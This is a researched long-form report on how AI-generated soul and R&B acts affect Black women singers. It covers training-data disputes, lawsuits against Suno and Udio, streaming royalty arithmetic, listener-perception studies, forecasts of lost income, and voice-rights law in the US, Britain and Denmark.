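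Streaming services removed the original after takedown notices. It reportedly had enough plays to make Billboard's Hot 100 but did not appear there. On 24 November Haven released a version sung by Kaitlin Aragon, much as Black Box had replaced Loleatta Holloway's vocal with Heather Small's. FAMM objected to both versions and wanted a share of the royalties for Smith and her co-writers. The Fader's *HAVEN. vs. Jorja Smith* (2025) still described it as a legal dispute in early December.

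FAMM's broadest objection is to the new version. Aragon is a real singer, so her recording is not a clone, but FAMM argues that a model trained on Smith's songs generated what she sings. If a court accepted that, the people whose work Suno was trained on would have some claim to almost every song made with it, probably including "Into the Blue."

### SZA and the 238 songs

In March 2026, SZA complained that AI affected Black music disproportionately. In June, she wrote on Instagram, "Jus checked and music AI has trained off 238 of my songs" (quoted in Wicker, 2026, *SZA's music has been used to train AI without her consent*). She was certain that some of the songs were unreleased.

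She had used AI Watchdog, a search tool from The Atlantic. The magazine's reporter Alex Reisner found four collections of songs circulating among AI developers and made them searchable. The largest, made by the German non-profit LAION, has 12.3 million tracks, Schmahl reports on the music technology site Gearnews. Another has 9 million, and the other two have more than 100,000 each.

A listing doesn't show that any particular company used the song. Three of the collections contain only links, so a developer who wants the audio has to download it from YouTube or Spotify. The fourth comes from the Free Music Archive, a site used mostly by independent musicians. Google has written about training on this fourth collection, and Stability AI has used part of it. A star like SZA is much more likely to appear in the other three, but Reisner couldn't establish who had used them. LAION released its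 list in November 2024, months after the labels first sued Suno, so Suno's early models can hardly have depended on it. Some people use the list for purposes other than training. *Bias beyond Borders* (Solak, Grötschla et al., 2025), for example, compared real songs from it with the output of commercial generators.

SZA has probably released fewer than 238 different songs, so that count likely includes duplicates, remixes and guest appearances. Interspace Music's *The Atlantic Launches AI Watchdog Tool to Check Songs in Training Data* (2026) notes that the tool lists some songs more than once. The count could also include unreleased songs from leaks that fans posted on YouTube.

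SZA therefore claimed more than the tool can show, but she is probably still right. Suno wrote in a 2024 court filing that it had trained on "essentially all" music files of reasonable quality on the open internet, and SZA's hits are easy to find there.

SZA also claimed that the producer Diplo "has equity in Suno" and was trying to train it on "the best and brightest Black minds" among writers and producers. Kaloi (2026) reported her posts in *SZA Torches 'Disgusting' AI Music, Claims Diplo Is Training Models*. She urged Black musicians not to give away their "vibranium", the precious metal in *Black Panther*. She gave no evidence for either claim about Diplo. If she is right, though, he was at least asking songwriters, who could refuse or name a price, whereas SZA never had that choice about her own records.

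Before these posts, Suno's spokesperson, Rachel Racusen, told Reisner that the company had safeguards against impersonation. She didn't answer his questions about the lawsuit or acknowledge that any specific song was in the training data.

### White AI singers and Blanco Brown

SZA also wrote, "I AINT HEARD A WHITE AI SONG YET," but several had already come out. WNYC's *How AI Songs Got on Your Spotify Playlist* opens with "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, whose persona is a white cowboy, then discusses The Velvet Sundown, presented as an old-fashioned rock band. The Spectator mentions two suspected AI acts, Cade Winslow and Cody Crotchburn, though the second is plainly a joke. Sienna Rose also began as a white redhead with a guitar.

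SZA may have meant that AI acts disproportionately use Black styles. Xania Monet, Solomon Ray, IngaRose, Eddie Dalton and Sienna Rose are all R&B, gospel or blues acts, but they may not be representative, since reporters chose to cover them, often because of download charts. Testing the claim would require a count of AI acts by genre and by the persona's race, and there doesn't seem to be one.

Breaking Rust is also an awkward counterexample. In November 2025 Blanco Brown, a Black country singer best known for "The Git Up", told the Associated Press that friends had been calling him because Breaking Rust's "Walk My Walk" sounded like him. One said that somebody had used AI to make a white version of him. Brown responded by recording the song himself.

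The resemblance that friends noticed doesn't prove that anybody cloned Brown, and country music has plenty of gravelly voices. But if they heard correctly, the most successful white AI singer is a white character with a Black man's sound. That would be closer to what happened to Big Mama Thornton than the Sienna Rose case is, and it would support SZA's larger complaint while disproving her claim as she worded it.

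Studies of genre imbalance in music generators mostly compare parts of the world, so they don't settle whether Black singers' recordings are used to make AI soul music. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe a review of training datasets, which found that non-Western genres supply only a small fraction of the hours. Solak and colleagues generated 73,000 tracks with commercial systems, in styles from 79 countries. Quality was much worse for regions with little recorded music available, and some regional styles sounded like mainstream ones. In *Who Gets Heard?*, Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) worry about distorted ragas and cultural erasure.

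Black American singers have almost the opposite problem. R&B is mainstream, so AI generators have enough of it to learn from that their imitations can compete with these singers. None of these studies shows that Black American music makes up a larger share of the training data than white pop or country.

### What the courts have decided

The three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio in June 2024. Warner has since settled with both, and Universal has settled with Udio. Universal and Sony are still suing Suno, and Sony is still suing Udio. The main defence Suno and Udio have raised is fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, depending on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market.

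Nobody will know for some time whether that defence works for Suno. The original case covers 560 recordings, and in September 2026 Universal and Sony filed a second case over 60,202 more. In its reply, Suno admits that it got audio from YouTube with the downloading program YT-DLP but denies that this was unlawful, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Suno then asked the judge to pause the new case until he rules on fair use in the old one. The deadline for the motions that could produce such a ruling is now 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). In *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026), Tech Times had expected a ruling in summer 2026.

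Sony's case against Udio is heading for the same argument over fair use. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge vacates order that sealed Udio's 'confidential' data* reports that Udio has made much the same admission about YouTube. The judge refused Sony's request to add more than 30,000 recordings to the case, so Sony filed a separate suit. Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* describes the new suit as covering thousands of recordings.

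Musicians without a major label have also sued. In August, the Massachusetts judge let most of a proposed class action by the country singer Tony Justice and other independent artists go ahead, Music Business Worldwide reports. They claim, among other things, that Suno's songs are unauthorised derivative works, meaning new works based on theirs. This is the legal claim closest to what critics say about Sienna Rose. In May, a New York judge dismissed a similar claim against Udio but let the musicians rewrite it, according to MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026).

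Both judges have allowed claims that the companies broke through technical protections to get the audio. Those claims could succeed even if training AI on a recording turns out to be fair use. A company might then have to pay damages for how it downloaded SZA's records but still be free to train on them.

A Munich court is the only one to have ruled against Suno. On 31 July 2026 it found that Suno's v3.5 and v4 models had infringed six compositions through copies made for training, memorisation and the songs they generated. It applied American law to the training copies, which Suno had made in the United States, and rejected fair use. The ruling is not final. Pinsent Masons explains that the claim came from GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and publishers. A singer like Thornton, who made a song famous but owned no part of it, would get nothing from the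 decision.

The music company Reservoir's October suit, reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (2026), also concerns songs rather than voices. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports that the singer Jason Isbell and others accuse Suno of exploiting the attributes that identify a musician. That accusation comes closer to the interests of a soul singer who owns neither her songs nor her recordings.

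### Who gets paid under the licences

The settlements came with licences for new products. In September 2026 Suno launched its v6 models in partnership with Warner, BMG and the distributor Believe, and said it would retire the old ones, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). KSL's *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* reports that users can make music inspired by the licensed work of "participating artists", which suggests that performers have some say. But in June, groups representing artists, songwriters and managers had protested against licences that include people by default.

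No independent party has checked everything Suno used to train v6. Universal and Sony allege that Suno developed it partly from the output of its older models and users' reactions to that output. If that is true, a singer's unlicensed work could have influenced a licensed product.

The companies announced their settlements without publishing the rates. The money normally goes first to whoever owns the recordings, and the singer's share depends on her contract. In June, the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner companies, alleging that they had licensed recordings to Suno and Udio without notifying the union or paying the musicians who played on them. No court has ruled on the claim. The federation mainly represents instrumentalists, while session singers usually belong to another union, SAG-AFTRA, so a victory would not automatically help a singer working as Darlene Love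 did in 1962.

Paying singers according to their influence on each new song would seem fairer, but nobody can reliably measure that influence with a generator like Suno. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* tests a different kind of generator, which takes recordings instead of text as prompts and logs each one. The researchers checked the output for material from training songs that weren't in the log and rarely found any, though they tested only one model on one catalogue and could have missed some copies. Such a log identifies the recordings a user chose, but it doesn't show how much everyone else whose work trained the model influenced the result. Kadish Morris's complaint that AI's influences are untraceable is therefore partly about how companies chose to build these products and partly about a problem no design has yet solved.

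### Which tool made Sienna Rose's songs?

Probably Suno, though the only evidence is Pex's detector, and the operator has not confirmed it.

If Pex is right that Sienna Rose's songs were made with Suno, they came from models that Suno trained before it had the partners it now advertises, because it released v6 about nine months after most of the songs came out. Suno's account of its training data would then make it almost certain that recordings by Black women helped produce Sienna Rose's voice, though the account doesn't name any of them.

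Suno users can upload audio for the software to rework as well as type a description, so the operator could have based one of these songs on a real woman's demo, with or without her knowledge. The account's history would probably show whether this happened, but only Suno and the operator can see it.

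## Do AI singers take listeners and income from Black women who sing?

AI soul acts take some money from human singers, because most streaming services pay everyone from the same pool of money. How much a particular Black woman singer loses depends on what her listeners would have played without the AI songs, and nobody appears to have measured that.

### How a streaming service divides its money

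Most services use a pro-rata royalty pool, a payment system that divides streaming revenue by each recording's share of all streams. If the pool holds *R* dollars and listeners play *N* streams, a recording with *n* of those streams earns

*R* × *n* / *N*.

In an example with invented numbers, a pool of $100 million divided among 25 billion streams pays $0.004 a stream. Green's *Streaming Broke Musicians First* gives a range of $0.003 to $0.005 for Spotify. At $0.004 a stream, an AI singer with 12 million plays would earn $48,000, and a human singer with 1 million plays would earn $4,000.

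If the AI singer's listeners had turned the music off instead, the service would divide the same $100 million among 24.988 billion streams. Each stream would be worth slightly more, and the human singer would gain about $1.92. Other performers would share all of the AI act's $48,000 in proportion to their plays, so much of it would go to stars.

If a tenth of the AI singer's plays had gone to the human singer instead, those 1.2 million streams would have earned her about $4,800 and more than doubled her income. The AI act earns $48,000 whether or not it draws away her listeners, but she loses 2,500 times as much if it does.

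Frantz writes that AI acts' royalties "come directly at the expense of human artists". That is true of human artists as a group, unless AI music enlarges the royalty pool by attracting new subscribers. But this doesn't establish how much any one singer loses, which could be a few dollars or half her income.

Fake plays cause only the smaller kind of loss. A bot wouldn't otherwise have been listening to Olivia Dean, so she loses no listeners, but any royalties from its plays leave less for everyone else. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, and the law firm Venable (2026) warn about fraud for this reason.

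A singer who doesn't own her recordings gets only part of this money, and the smallest acts may get none. Green says that since April 2024 Spotify has paid only for tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months, and that 88 percent of tracks on streaming services had fewer than 1,000 streams in 2025. A newcomer whose tracks fall below that threshold earns no Spotify royalties, but she can still lose listeners who might have helped her reach it.

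### How much do people listen to AI music?

Deezer, which publishes unusually detailed figures, was receiving more than 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in 2025, or 28 percent of its uploads, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer are now fully AI-generated*. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that the count had doubled to 60,000, or 39 percent, by January 2026. AI tracks passed half of daily uploads for the first time in July, according to Belfiore's *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* (2026). Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports the latest figures, nearly 90,000 tracks a day and more than half of uploads on peak days.

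AI uploads alone don't reduce singers' royalties, because a song that nobody plays earns nothing. AI tracks' share of streams on Deezer has also grown, from about 0.5 percent in 2025 to between 1 and 3 percent, but it is still much smaller than their share of uploads. Deezer classed up to 85 percent of AI-track streams as fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8 percent of all streams, and it pays no royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent.

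If 85 percent of plays of AI tracks are fake, real listening to those tracks makes up between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of Deezer's streams. A human singer who earned $4,000 from Deezer would then lose at most about $18 because AI tracks take a share of the royalty pool. The reported figure is "up to 85 percent", so the fake share may be lower. If it were half, she could lose about $60. Neither sum includes income she lost because her own listeners switched to an AI act.

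Deezer is a poor guide to Spotify, however, because it keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, while Spotify's recommendations led several people to Sienna Rose. Frantz reports that in late January 2026, six of Spotify's top 50 trending songs in the United States were fully AI-generated. Trending songs are the ones spreading fastest, so this count doesn't measure AI music's share of all listening on Spotify.

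People who switch to Deezer provide some evidence about AI music on the services they left. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined in October, nearly 57 percent already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none.

However, a library counts even if only one of its tracks is flagged as AI, so a detector's occasional mistakes can inflate the share. If a detector wrongly flagged one human-made song in every 1,000, it would find at least one "AI" track in about 39 percent of libraries that contained 500 songs, all by humans. The survey answers and the library scans also come from different people. The comparison still suggests that many listeners hear AI music without knowing it, but it doesn't show how often they play it.

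### What would people have played instead?

An AI song can more easily replace a human singer's if listeners can't tell them apart. The best-known evidence is Deezer and Ipsos's 2025 test, in which 97 percent of 9,000 people failed to sort two AI songs from one real one. That result is odd, because someone who tossed a coin for each song would get all three right 12.5 percent of the time, but only 3 percent of participants did. Perhaps most people assumed that at least two of the songs were by humans, in which case the test measured their expectations as well as their ability to hear the difference.

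*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a more informative experiment. The researchers took songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit and paired each with a song by an independent musician from a collection that predates Suno. Participants heard four pairs and could answer that one song, both or neither was AI, or that they couldn't tell. A fifth pair, which included the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, tested whether they were paying attention. The researchers kept 308 of the 653 people who logged in.

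People who picked one song from a random pair as AI were right 53 percent of the time, no better than chance. When the two songs were very similar, they were right 66 percent of the time, or 75 percent if the songs had lyrics. In 43 percent of all answers, people didn't pick one song, and those answers were always wrong. Including those, only about a third of answers were correct.

Singing helped participants tell AI songs from human ones. They mentioned vocals most when explaining their choices, and those who concentrated on vocal or technical details did better, as did people who had played an instrument for more than ten years. A keen soul listener might therefore do better than average with Sienna Rose, particularly if her song comes straight after one by Olivia Dean. But the participants knew they were listening for AI, unlike someone who puts on a playlist while cooking. None of the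 pairs was soul or R&B, and Suno has released newer models since the researchers collected their songs in February 2025.

Figueiredo and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison by Grötschla and colleagues, in which participants generally preferred AI songs to closely matched songs by independent artists. This is worrying for unknown singers, though choosing between two unfamiliar songs is different from giving up a favorite singer.

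Labeling music as AI-made might make people less willing to listen. To separate the effect of the label from that of the sound, *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) compared listeners who saw correct labels, swapped labels or none. It used four one-minute pieces, two of them from Suno. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), which had 178 participants, compared those told that AI had composed the music with those told that it came from film soundtracks. Both studies measured reactions to music the researchers had chosen, so they don't show what listeners would choose to play next, and royalties depend on that choice.

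Pollsters have asked people about AI music, but only in hypothetical terms. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 41 percent of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music, down from 45 percent a year earlier, while 61 percent said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the data company Luminate in which interest in AI music fell between May and November, though about a third of people were indifferent. These answers may not match what people do. Sienna Rose's audience, for example, kept growing at first after the press exposed her.

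### The forecasts of lost income

Frantz cites an estimate that AI artists will take nearly 25 percent of human creators' income by 2028. The figure matches one in CISAC's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI in Music, and Audiovisual* (2024). CISAC, a confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other authors, commissioned the study from the consultancy PMP Strategy. The firm estimated that 24 percent of music creators' income, or €4 billion, would be at risk in 2028, and €10 billion over five years.

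They took the royalties that collecting societies received in 2023, split them by source and projected each part to 2028. They then estimated that AI music would take 30 percent of digital royalties and 22 percent of those from television, radio and background music in public places.

These percentages are the estimates of substitution that the royalty illustration requires, but the consultants got them from interviews and workshops with people in the industry, not from observing listeners. The participants included the collecting societies themselves, which had an interest in showing that the threat was large. "At risk" is also a weaker claim than Frantz's prediction that AI artists will "snatch away" the money.

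The forecast uses "music creators" to mean songwriters, as Complete Music Update points out, and performers' losses on recordings would be additional. A woman who only sings other people's songs isn't counted. The consultants also left out voice cloning because it mostly concerns performers' rights.

Only about €0.9 billion of the €4 billion would come from music streaming, where the consultants expected AI to do best in "mood" playlists that people half listen to. Soul singers with devoted fans should therefore have less reason to worry than those whose songs are used as background music, though Sienna Rose's soft, undemanding songs would work well as background music.

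The forecast already looks too high. The consultants expected AI music to bring in about 5 percent of streaming revenue in 2025 and nearly 20 percent in 2028. On Deezer, AI tracks made up about 0.5 percent of streams at one point in 2025 and no more than 3 percent by January 2026, and Deezer paid nothing for the many plays it identified as fraudulent. Services that recommend AI songs may be closer to the forecast, but to match it, their AI share would have to be much higher than Deezer's.

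CISAC repeated the forecast in its 2025 report. Schlinger (2026), in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*, writes that CISAC's 2026 report shows record royalties, up just over 11 percent, partly because of a one-off boost from the United States. That doesn't refute the forecast, because songwriters' income could keep growing and still be lower in 2028 than it would have been without AI.

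Other forecasts are similar. GEMA, the German society that sued Suno, and its French counterpart SACEM estimate that 27 percent of their members' income is at risk. HBS Economics (2025) expects the Danish music industry to lose 28 percent of its revenue in 2030, according to the Danish version of its report on the press-release service Via Ritzau. But HBS cites the CISAC study and the work for GEMA and SACEM, so the three forecasts are not independent.

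A Hungarian forecast from August 2026 is more relevant to singers because it covers performers and record labels as well as songwriters. Based on market data and 16 interviews, it estimates that about 19 percent of royalties will be at risk in 2028 (Ancsy 2026, *ProArt*).

### What AI acts have earned

Xania Monet earned more than $52,000 in a few months and had more than 44 million streams, according to BET's *The Soul Has Left the Studio*. That works out to about a tenth of a cent per stream, less than a third of the rate in the illustration, so the earnings figure probably covers a shorter period or fewer countries than the stream count.

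Even $52,000 is a small loss when thousands of performers share it, but it would matter a great deal if most of it came from a few R&B singers. Some of the money presumably went to Telisha Jones, the Black woman who writes Monet's lyrics. Black women who sing may therefore have lost more income to Monet than Black women in music lost overall.

Nobody has published Sienna Rose's financial accounts. Frantz estimated in February 2026 that the act would make more than $1 million that year if it stayed as popular. Frantz also attributed the act to Nostalgic Records, an AI-only label, but nobody has confirmed this. At $0.004 a stream, $1 million requires 250 million plays, or about five a month from each of the four million listeners the act then had. The estimate was reasonable in February, but by September the audience had fallen to about 438,000 listeners, who would bring in about $9,000 a month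 at the same five plays each.

That is still a good income from streaming. Green says only 1.4 percent of Spotify's artists earn more than $1,000 a year from the service. Most human singers earned very little there before AI acts arrived, so losing royalties may hurt them less than losing chances to be heard.

### Airplay, record deals and session work

An AI act most clearly takes a human's place on radio, because a station can play only so many songs in an hour. When Xania Monet entered Billboard's Adult R&B Airplay chart, another act missed a place on it, and the stations that played her left out another song. That song was probably R&B and may well have been by a Black woman, but nobody has identified it.

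Places on download charts are also limited, but they are worth less. Green reports that about 2,500 downloads put Breaking Rust at number one on the country sales chart. The headlines that followed were probably worth far more than the sales, and they could have helped an unknown human singer.

It is harder to tell whether record deals for AI acts take money from human singers. A label that spends money on an AI act has less for other artists. But Hallwood Media, which signed Monet, has also invested in Suno, according to Green, and may have wanted a successful Suno artist in particular. If so, the money might never have gone to a human singer.

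R&B star Victoria Monét has complained that the AI singer Monet's avatar looks very much like her. She told Vanity Fair the resemblance made it "hard to comprehend" that nobody had used her name in a prompt, Green reports. If the shared name and the resemblance confused listeners, some who were looking for her might have played the AI act instead. But she complained about identity and didn't claim to have lost streams.

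Losses in session and demo work are the hardest to count, because a producer who generates a backing vocal has no reason to record whom they would otherwise have hired. Suno's users make about 7 million songs a day, according to Frantz. Nearly all of those songs surely would not have been made otherwise, but if even one in 10,000 replaced a paid session, that would be 700 sessions a day worldwide. The one in 10,000 is a guess, and there seems to be no survey that measures the actual rate.

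### What Black Canadian artists report

Black women may be more vulnerable than other singers to the same loss of income. Dada cites a 2024 survey by the Canadian firm Hill Strategies in which 85 percent of artists who were Indigenous, Black or people of colour reported financial stress in their careers, compared with 64 percent of white artists. Racialized people held 27 percent of all jobs in Canada but only 19 percent of artist roles and 16 percent of leadership roles in the arts, according to the firm's analysis of the 2021 census.

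AI singers can't have caused most of that gap, because the census predates Suno. Dada says the survey didn't establish whether AI contributed to the stress. The figures cover all the arts and don't separate out Black women, let alone singers. But they suggest that many of these artists couldn't easily afford to lose even a small part of their income.

Dada's article, published in September 2026 under a headline about Black Canadian artists "being displaced by AI", relies mainly on interviews with three people. Only one of them, Lala Noel, is a singer. She connects the extra competition she has noticed with a longer history of racism affecting "what gets put at the forefront both musically and otherwise". She doesn't describe losing a booking, a contract or a sum of money to an AI act.

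Noel's grandmother listened to AI soul singers, but her story doesn't show who lost listeners or income as a result. She might otherwise have played Aretha Franklin's records, and the money would have gone to the owners of those old recordings rather than to a Black woman working today.

Latifat Busari, a poet in Edmonton, comes closer to describing how AI replaces paid work. Busari says arts funding cuts have made it hard for people to hire talent, and that when a project's money runs out halfway, "people eventually give in" and accept what AI companies offer. By that account, the artist may have lost the job for lack of money before anyone turned to AI. Federal spending on arts, culture and heritage fell from $4.64 billion in 2023–24 to $4.53 billion in 2025–26, and the Canada Council for the Arts has since lost nearly $10 million more.

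The third artist, Stina Baudin, makes textiles, and some of her beadwork takes more than a year. AI music doesn't compete with her. Her difficulty is letting Black audiences know about her work.

Testimony like this is good evidence of what artists have noticed and what they fear. It can also point researchers to losses that streaming figures miss, such as when a project switches to AI without announcing it. But three people chosen by a journalist can't show how common those losses are, and they can't know what listeners would have played instead of an AI song.

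No published study appears to measure the effect of AI singers on Black women specifically. The effect would be hard to measure with national surveys, since Canada, for example, has only about 6,400 Black artists across all the arts. Streaming services could measure it much more easily. Spotify could compare people to whom it recommended Sienna Rose with similar people to whom it didn't, and see whether the first group later played less Olivia Dean or fewer little-known neo-soul singers. It would also need to know which of those singers are Black women, which it can't tell from play counts.

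A simpler step would be to publish AI music's share of listening in each genre. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) suggests that platforms could report on synthetic content by music category or royalty pool. If AI acts had 10 percent of neo-soul listening and 1 percent of everything else, a small overall average would hide a serious problem for the women who sing neo-soul.

Deezer may soon have some evidence of its own, because it plans to add a switch before the end of 2026 that removes AI-generated music from a user's search results. If people who turn it on then play more human soul singers, some of the AI plays were probably replacing human ones. But most of them will already dislike AI music, so the result may not apply to listeners who like Sienna Rose and don't mind how her songs were made.

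## What protection do the law and the platforms give a singer?

A singer who thinks an AI act has taken her voice can sue or ask streaming services to remove the songs. Her chances depend mostly on whether people recognise her in the recording. If somebody has cloned her voice, she has a fair case under the laws of several American states. If the act blends many singers' voices, as Sienna Rose seems to, probably none of them has a claim over the result, and most streaming services would leave the songs up.

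### Why American copyright allows sound-alikes

The copyright in a recording covers only the actual sounds on it. Section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act lets anybody make a sound-alike, a new recording that imitates a singer's voice or style without copying an existing recording. A producer can hire a singer to imitate every detail of a famous soul record, as long as she sings it anew and the songwriter gets the standard fee. If the song is new, the producer doesn't owe that fee.

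Congress gave recordings federal copyright in the early 1970s mainly to stop the sale of pirated tapes, and it chose not to let record companies control imitations. Suno has relied on that choice in court, arguing that its software produces new sounds, which can't infringe the copyright in an old recording however similar the two are. This argument applies only to finished songs. It doesn't address whether Suno could lawfully copy recordings to train its models, which is the main question in the training lawsuits.

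### Bette Midler and Tom Waits

Where copyright doesn't protect a singer, she may be able to use her right of publicity, the legal right to control commercial use of her identity. In the United States this right varies by state, and the leading cases on voices were decided under California law.

In 1985, Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" for a car commercial. When her manager refused, the agency hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backing singers, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The agency had a licence for the song and never used Midler's name or picture, but in *Midler v. Ford* (1988) a federal appeals court decided that she could sue. It held that anyone who deliberately imitates a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product takes something that belongs to the singer. A jury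 awarded Midler $400,000.

Tom Waits won a larger sum over a Doritos radio commercial in which another singer imitated his raspy voice. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the same appeals court upheld $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. The trial judge had told jurors that the imitation had to make people who knew Waits's voice believe he was singing, not just remind them of him. Sienna Rose reminds listeners of several singers, but hardly anyone seems to have mistaken her for one of them.

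These rulings favor famous singers, because a session singer might have sung on a hundred records and still find it hard to prove that the public knows her voice. Both cases also concerned advertisements. American courts give songs and other creative works more First Amendment protection than commercials, so a singer who sued over an imitation in an ordinary pop record could lose.

Copyright can defeat a publicity claim. Debra Laws, a Black R&B singer, recorded "Very Special" in 1981. Her label, Elektra, later licensed a sample of it to Sony for "All I Have", a 2003 hit by Jennifer Lopez and LL Cool J. Laws sued Sony for misusing her voice, and in 2006 the appeals court that had sided with Midler and Waits ruled against her. The judges held that her complaint was really about the use of a copyrighted recording, which federal copyright law governs. Midler and Waits had avoided this problem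 because nobody had used their recordings.

A singer whose label licenses her records to an AI company could face the same obstacle, though no court seems to have decided such a case. She might have a better claim against a company that hired an imitator than against one that used her licensed records.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, removes several of these limits. The state already protected people's names, photographs and likenesses, and the act added their voices. It covers any sound readily identifiable and attributable to a particular person, whether it is the person's real voice or a simulation. The singer doesn't have to be famous, and the use doesn't have to be an advertisement. Anyone who knowingly releases the voice without permission can be liable.

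The act also applies to people who supply software whose main purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission. That covers a website that offers clones of named stars, but probably not Suno, which people mostly use to make songs that don't imitate a particular person's voice.

A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on a singer's behalf. This helps a singer who can't afford a lawyer, as long as she and the company want the same thing.

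### The NO FAKES Act

Members of Congress have been trying to create a national version of this right. The US Copyright Office recommended one in July 2024, after finding existing laws too narrow and inconsistent. The bill of 20 May 2026 is the fourth version in about three years, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*.

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would let people control their digital replicas. The bill defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that is "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual", meaning a human being, living or dead. A later draft, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), keeps the "readily identifiable" test.

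As introduced, the bill would have given session singers substantial protection. A singer could not have sold the right outright during her lifetime. She could have licensed it for up to ten years at a time, in a signed agreement with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, unless a union contract on replicas set other terms. A singer in Darlene Love's position in 1962 could have taken a flat fee for the day without permanently giving up control of her voice.

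The bill would also make a distributor liable if it knowingly sent an unauthorised replica to a streaming service. Once a singer complained, the service would have to remove the song and block identical copies. But the makers of AI tools would be liable only for products aimed at copying "specifically identified" people, so Suno would probably not be liable under this bill either. According to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, the bill would override future state laws on digital replicas, so a state that later wanted to protect singers more strongly than Congress had might be unable to.

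The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June, Donaldson (2026) reports. On 30 September, Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked the full Senate to pass it without a formal vote. Any one senator can block such a request, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, did. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), Cruz feared that the bill might apply to the AI images President Trump shares or to satire from sites like The Onion. The bill as introduced exempts satire and parody, though a comedian might still have to prove in court that a joke qualified.

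Cruz had voted for the bill in committee, and the Democratic co-sponsor Chris Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". There is no sign that it has moved since September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### Britain and Denmark

Britain has no general right of publicity, so a celebrity usually relies on passing off, a claim that somebody has misled the public into thinking she made or approved a product. Rihanna won such a case against the clothes shop Topshop, which had sold a T-shirt with her photograph on it, and the Court of Appeal upheld her victory in 2015. She won because her fans were likely to think she had authorised the shirt, not because the judges recognised a general right to control her image.

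Jorja Smith could make a similar argument about "I Run", particularly since Haven's posts used her name as a hashtag. A singer without a public following would find that argument much harder to make. In December 2024, in a consultation on copyright and AI, the British government asked whether the country needed a new right covering voices and likenesses. No bill to create one appears to have followed.

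Denmark has gone further, with a government bill introduced in October 2026 to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes. The bill follows a broad political agreement from June 2025. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that it would still allow satire, parody and political or social criticism, except for misinformation that poses serious dangers to others. Culture minister Zenia Stampe hopes it can take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

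The draft that the Danish government circulated in 2025 had separate protections for ordinary people's features and for artists' performances. The second is promising for singers, because much of what a soul singer contributes is in how she performs. But it would cover only imitations of a particular artist's performance.

### A clone, a near resemblance and a blend

Suppose somebody trains a voice model on SZA's records and releases a song in her cloned voice. She could probably sue under Tennessee's law if the song was available there, and perhaps under California's, where her fame would help her case. The NO FAKES Act would give her a claim nationwide. Copyright would help her less than people assume. When Drake and The Weeknd's label got a fake song with their voices taken down in 2023, its clearest copyright claim reportedly concerned a short sampled tag naming the producer Metro Boomin,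 not the cloned voices.

State law may also protect singers who aren't famous. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let two little-known voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, pursue state-law claims that the company Lovo had sold clones of their voices. He rejected their argument that the clones infringed copyright, because a new recording that imitates a voice doesn't copy an old recording.

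If a user asks Suno for a soulful woman's voice and gets one that many people take for Jorja Smith's, an American court would consider how many listeners actually believed it was her. In California, Smith would also have to show that the imitation was deliberate. Young & Rubicam's instructions to Hedwig proved that the agency wanted Midler's voice. A Suno user might get a resemblance without asking for one, and the prompt that would settle whether it was deliberate is stored in a private account.

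The NO FAKES Act would make intent less important, because the user could become liable by keeping the song online after learning that the voice was identifiably Smith's. However, it covers only computer-generated voices, so it would not apply to a human singer who happens to sound like Smith, or to the new version of "I Run", in which Kaitlin Aragon sings.

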